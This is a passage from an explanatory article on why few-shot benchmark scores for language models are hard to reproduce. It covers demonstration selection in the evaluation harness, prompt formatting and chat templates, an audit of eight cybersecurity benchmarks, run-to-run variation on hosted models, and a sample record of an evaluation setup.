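In each column, the option with the highest number is taken as the model's answer. That answer is right with no correction, wrong with the per-character correction and right with the subtraction. For one of the sources they compared, Gu and colleagues could only list the correction as undocumented or mixed.

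### How a harness builds the prompt

Many evaluators use the Language Model Evaluation Harness, open-source software from the research group EleutherAI. According to its *Task Configuration Reference*, the harness draws demonstrations at random by default. The `first_n` setting instead takes the first n examples in the source. An evaluator can also write the demonstrations into the configuration file.

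EleutherAI's *CLI Reference* lists 1234 as the default seed for the random draw, so repeating a command should repeat the draws. But the source code in EleutherAI's *Task Class* makes a new draw each time it builds a prompt, so by default it samples demonstrations for each question instead of using a fixed set. The seed may not identify the demonstrations for a given question, because a seeded generator repeats its draws in sequence. Skipping some questions or splitting them between processors can therefore pair a question with different demonstrations.

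The evaluator should also name the pool from which demonstrations are drawn. If no pool is set, the software uses the training questions, or the validation questions if there are no training questions. If neither set exists, it takes demonstrations from the test questions and displays a warning that this is not recommended.

For the geography exam, this part of the configuration could be:

```
task: geography_exam
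test_split: past_papers
fewshot_split: demonstrations
num_fewshot: 5
fewshot_config:
  sampler: first_n
metadata:
  version: 1.0
```

Here `demonstrations` is a file that contains only the five chosen questions, in the published order. The random setting would still use these five questions but could order them differently for each test question.

The exact text of the prompt matters, including the spaces. Gu and colleagues put a space before each option letter because most models' tokenizers give a letter at the start of a line a different token from the same letter after a space. The geography prompt has no such space, so the B in the list of options and the B after "Answer:" are probably different tokens. Both layouts are reasonable.

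For chat models, the setup also includes how the prompt is formatted. A chat template is the set of markers that separates a user's messages from the model's replies. According to EleutherAI's *Chat Templates*, when the harness applies one, it turns each demonstration into an exchange by default, so the solved answers look like the model's own earlier replies. A setting puts all the demonstrations into one user message instead. The evaluator can also add a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation. All these versions can be called "five-shot", so that label alone doesn't show which one was used.

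With the template, the harness also drops the space between "Answer:" and the letter. Version 0.4.6 changed this spacing, and EleutherAI lists the change as incompatible with earlier versions, so the same command can produce different prompts before and after an update.

The harness can't compare the probabilities of the answer letters through the chat interfaces that many companies offer, so the model has to write its answer and the harness has to find the letter in the reply.

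### What an audit of eight benchmarks changed

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, checked how well eight cybersecurity benchmarks specify such details. They looked for nine settings in each:

- the prompt template
- the chat format
- the decoding settings
- the maximum length of a reply
- the stop sequence, which is text that ends the reply when the model produces it
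- the rule for extracting an answer
- the rule for scoring it
- the treatment of unreadable replies
- the way of combining scores

The documentation left out 36 of the 72 settings and conflicted with the released code or examples on another eight. None of the benchmarks documented a stop sequence.

The researchers then ran ten models with each benchmark's original setup and with a common one, keeping the questions and answer keys the same. The common setup used each model's own chat template, generally took the most probable token, allowed longer replies and had no stop sequence. Another language model read the answers, and unreadable replies counted as wrong. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 would mean that the ten models kept their order, and −1 would mean that the order reversed.

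| Benchmark | Original average | Average with common setup | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-CS | 68.8% | 83.0% | −0.47 |
| SecEval | 39.3% | 71.4% | 0.03 |
| SECURE | 72.7% | 88.2% | 0.65 |
| CTI-Bench | 45.7% | 47.0% | 0.64 |
| AthenaBench | 48.0% | 58.3% | 0.42 |
| CyberMetric | 59.4% | 92.3% | 0.73 |
| RedSage-Bench | 75.2% | 84.6% | 0.71 |
| SecBench | 59.8% | 81.9% | 0.50 |

The rankings changed most on MMLU-CS and SecEval, although both come with fixed demonstrations. MMLU-CS, the computer security part of MMLU, was also the best documented of the eight, with only one setting missing. Anyone can therefore repeat its original procedure, but another equally defensible procedure gives a very different ranking. This is partly because the test is small. MMLU-CS has 100 questions, and all ten models scored between 74% and 90% with the common setup, so a few answers could move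 a model several places.

The largest changes in score came from outright failures. RedSage-Bench stopped each reply at the first line break, so Qwen3.6 scored zero because its reasoning contained a line break before the answer. Without that rule it scored 85.9%. SecEval limited replies to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16. Every request failed, and the model got 0.3% because the software found matching letters in the error messages. With a limit of 16 tokens it scored 81.4%.

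On one CTI-Bench task, the original software left unreadable replies out of the total. Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct, and scored 100%. Its score would have been 0.2% if the software had counted all 1,000 questions.

Most effects were much smaller. Changing the extraction rule moved one model by 79.7 points, but the median change among affected models was 1.3. Comparing letter probabilities instead of reading written answers made a median difference of 2.8 points. The direction of the difference also varied between models. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by probability and 45.7% by written answer, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by probability and 85.9% by written answer. Berriche and colleagues therefore present their common setup as one defensible choice, not the correct one. An evaluator who reads the raw replies before scoring would catch most of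 the large failures. Differences of one to three points are harder to notice, but they are large enough to reverse the order of X and Y.

### Repeated runs at temperature zero

Temperature controls how randomly a model's tokens are chosen. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so identical prompts should produce identical replies. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, tested this with five models accessed through commercial services. They set the temperature to zero, fixed the seed, and ran eight tasks ten times each, both with and without demonstrations. Four of the tasks were MMLU subjects with the standard five demonstrations. The table shows the percentage of questions in those subjects that a model answered the same way in all ten few-shot runs.

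| Subject | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public relations | 87.3 | 92.7 | 96.4 | 81.8 | 62.7 |
| European history | 94.5 | 81.2 | 82.4 | 73.3 | 55.2 |
| Professional accounting | 91.1 | 66.7 | 89.0 | 69.5 | 23.4 |
| College mathematics | 89.0 | 50.0 | 22.0 | 25.0 | 7.0 |

Many of these changes cancel out in the total score. Across all tasks, a model's best and worst runs differed by at most about 15 points. The paper mentions a 72-point gap for Mixtral in college mathematics, but that gap is between two hypothetical runs, one combining the model's best answer to each question and the other combining its worst.

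When Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own hardware without speed optimisations, the replies were identical every time. They suspect that commercial services introduce the variation by processing many users' requests together. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can matter. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 typically comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. If a different mix of requests changes the order of the calculations, two nearly tied tokens can swap ranks, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

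Longer replies give this more chances to happen, and the study found that models with longer outputs were less consistent. One-letter answers to geography questions should therefore be fairly stable, and long chains of reasoning less so. The five models are now old, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also changed some of its answers when Paruchuri and colleagues sent it the same prompt six times.

### Repeated runs with different seeds

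Evaluators often run reasoning models at a higher temperature, where a new seed gives new replies. *Jais 3* (2026) reports three runs of each of six Arabic-centred models on each benchmark, with only the seed changed. The standard deviation across the three runs was below one point for almost 90% of the results.

The variation was much larger on smaller tests. It averaged 3.1 points on a set of 100 questions about long documents and 1.3 points on 180 questions about Arab culture, but at most 0.2 on ArabicMMLU, which has more than 14,000 questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues found even more variation on competitions with 30 or 40 problems. If this noise shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, the results on the 100- and 180-question tests imply a standard deviation of about 0.7 to 1.3 points on a 600-question exam. The gap between two models that each vary this much would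 vary about 1.4 times as much, so a single run of each could easily produce a lead of 1.5 points by chance. These figures are rough because three runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation.

*Jais 3* is also a good example of record-keeping. It lists the exact revision of almost every downloadable model's weights and of most public datasets, and it links to a file with each model's sampling settings. The software ran offline during the tests so that no model or dataset could change partway through. But some test sets are local files without a public revision number, so an outsider needs copies of them to repeat the results.

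### A record for the geography exam

The harness can record much of the setup automatically. According to EleutherAI's *Python API*, its results include the task configuration, task version and number of demonstrations, along with the prompts and replies if the evaluator saves them. Berriche and colleagues recommend saving the raw replies so that anyone can apply a new extraction rule without running the model again. For a model that a company hosts, they recommend reporting its exact identifier and the time of the run.

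This invented example shows a completed record for model X, a base model that the evaluator runs on local hardware.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Score | 71.0% (426 of 600), 95% interval 67.4% to 74.6% |
| Model | Model X base, weights revision 7c1e4b2, 16-bit numbers |
| Test set | 600 past-paper questions, version 1.0, with question numbers, answer key and hash |
| Demonstration pool | 36 questions from the official sample test of 12 May 2026, after removal of overlaps |
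| Selection | Seed 20260512; the 143rd draw was the first to meet the published conditions |
| Order | Rivers, weather, economy, population, maps (answers B, D, B, A, C) |
| Prompt | Complete text in a public file, including spaces and line breaks |
| Chat template and system prompt | None |
| Decoding | Temperature 0, at most five new tokens, stop at a line break |
| Answer extraction | One letter from A to D, ignoring spaces; any other reply counts as wrong |
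| Unreadable replies | 3 of 600, included in the total |
| Software and hardware | Language Model Evaluation Harness 0.4.10, task version 1.0, one graphics processor, batch size 16 |
| Date of run | 20 November 2026 |
| Repeat run | Same answer to all 600 questions |
| Other demonstration sets | 70.5%, 68.5%, 69.0% and 71.5%; average of all five sets 70.1% |
| Comparison with model Y | X leads by 1.5 points with the main set and 0.6 on average; 95% interval for the average lead −3.2 to 4.4 |
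| Changes after scoring | None |

The last four rows let a reader judge a failed attempt to reproduce the score, though they don't help anyone rebuild the prompt. If someone else gets 70.8% with the same files, different hardware could explain the one-answer difference. A score of 65% would suggest that the setup was different.

### Signs that a score is not reproducible

A reader should doubt that anyone could reproduce a published few-shot score if the paper does any of the following:

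- It gives the number of demonstrations but not the questions or their order.
- It refers to "the standard prompt" without printing the text or linking to a fixed version.
- It names a hosted model without an exact version and a date.
- It doesn't say whether the model saw the answer options, or how the software read the answer.
- It leaves unreadable replies out of the total, or doesn't report how many there were.
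- It describes settings that differ from those in its published code.
- It relies on temperature zero or a fixed seed as proof that a hosted model's score will repeat.
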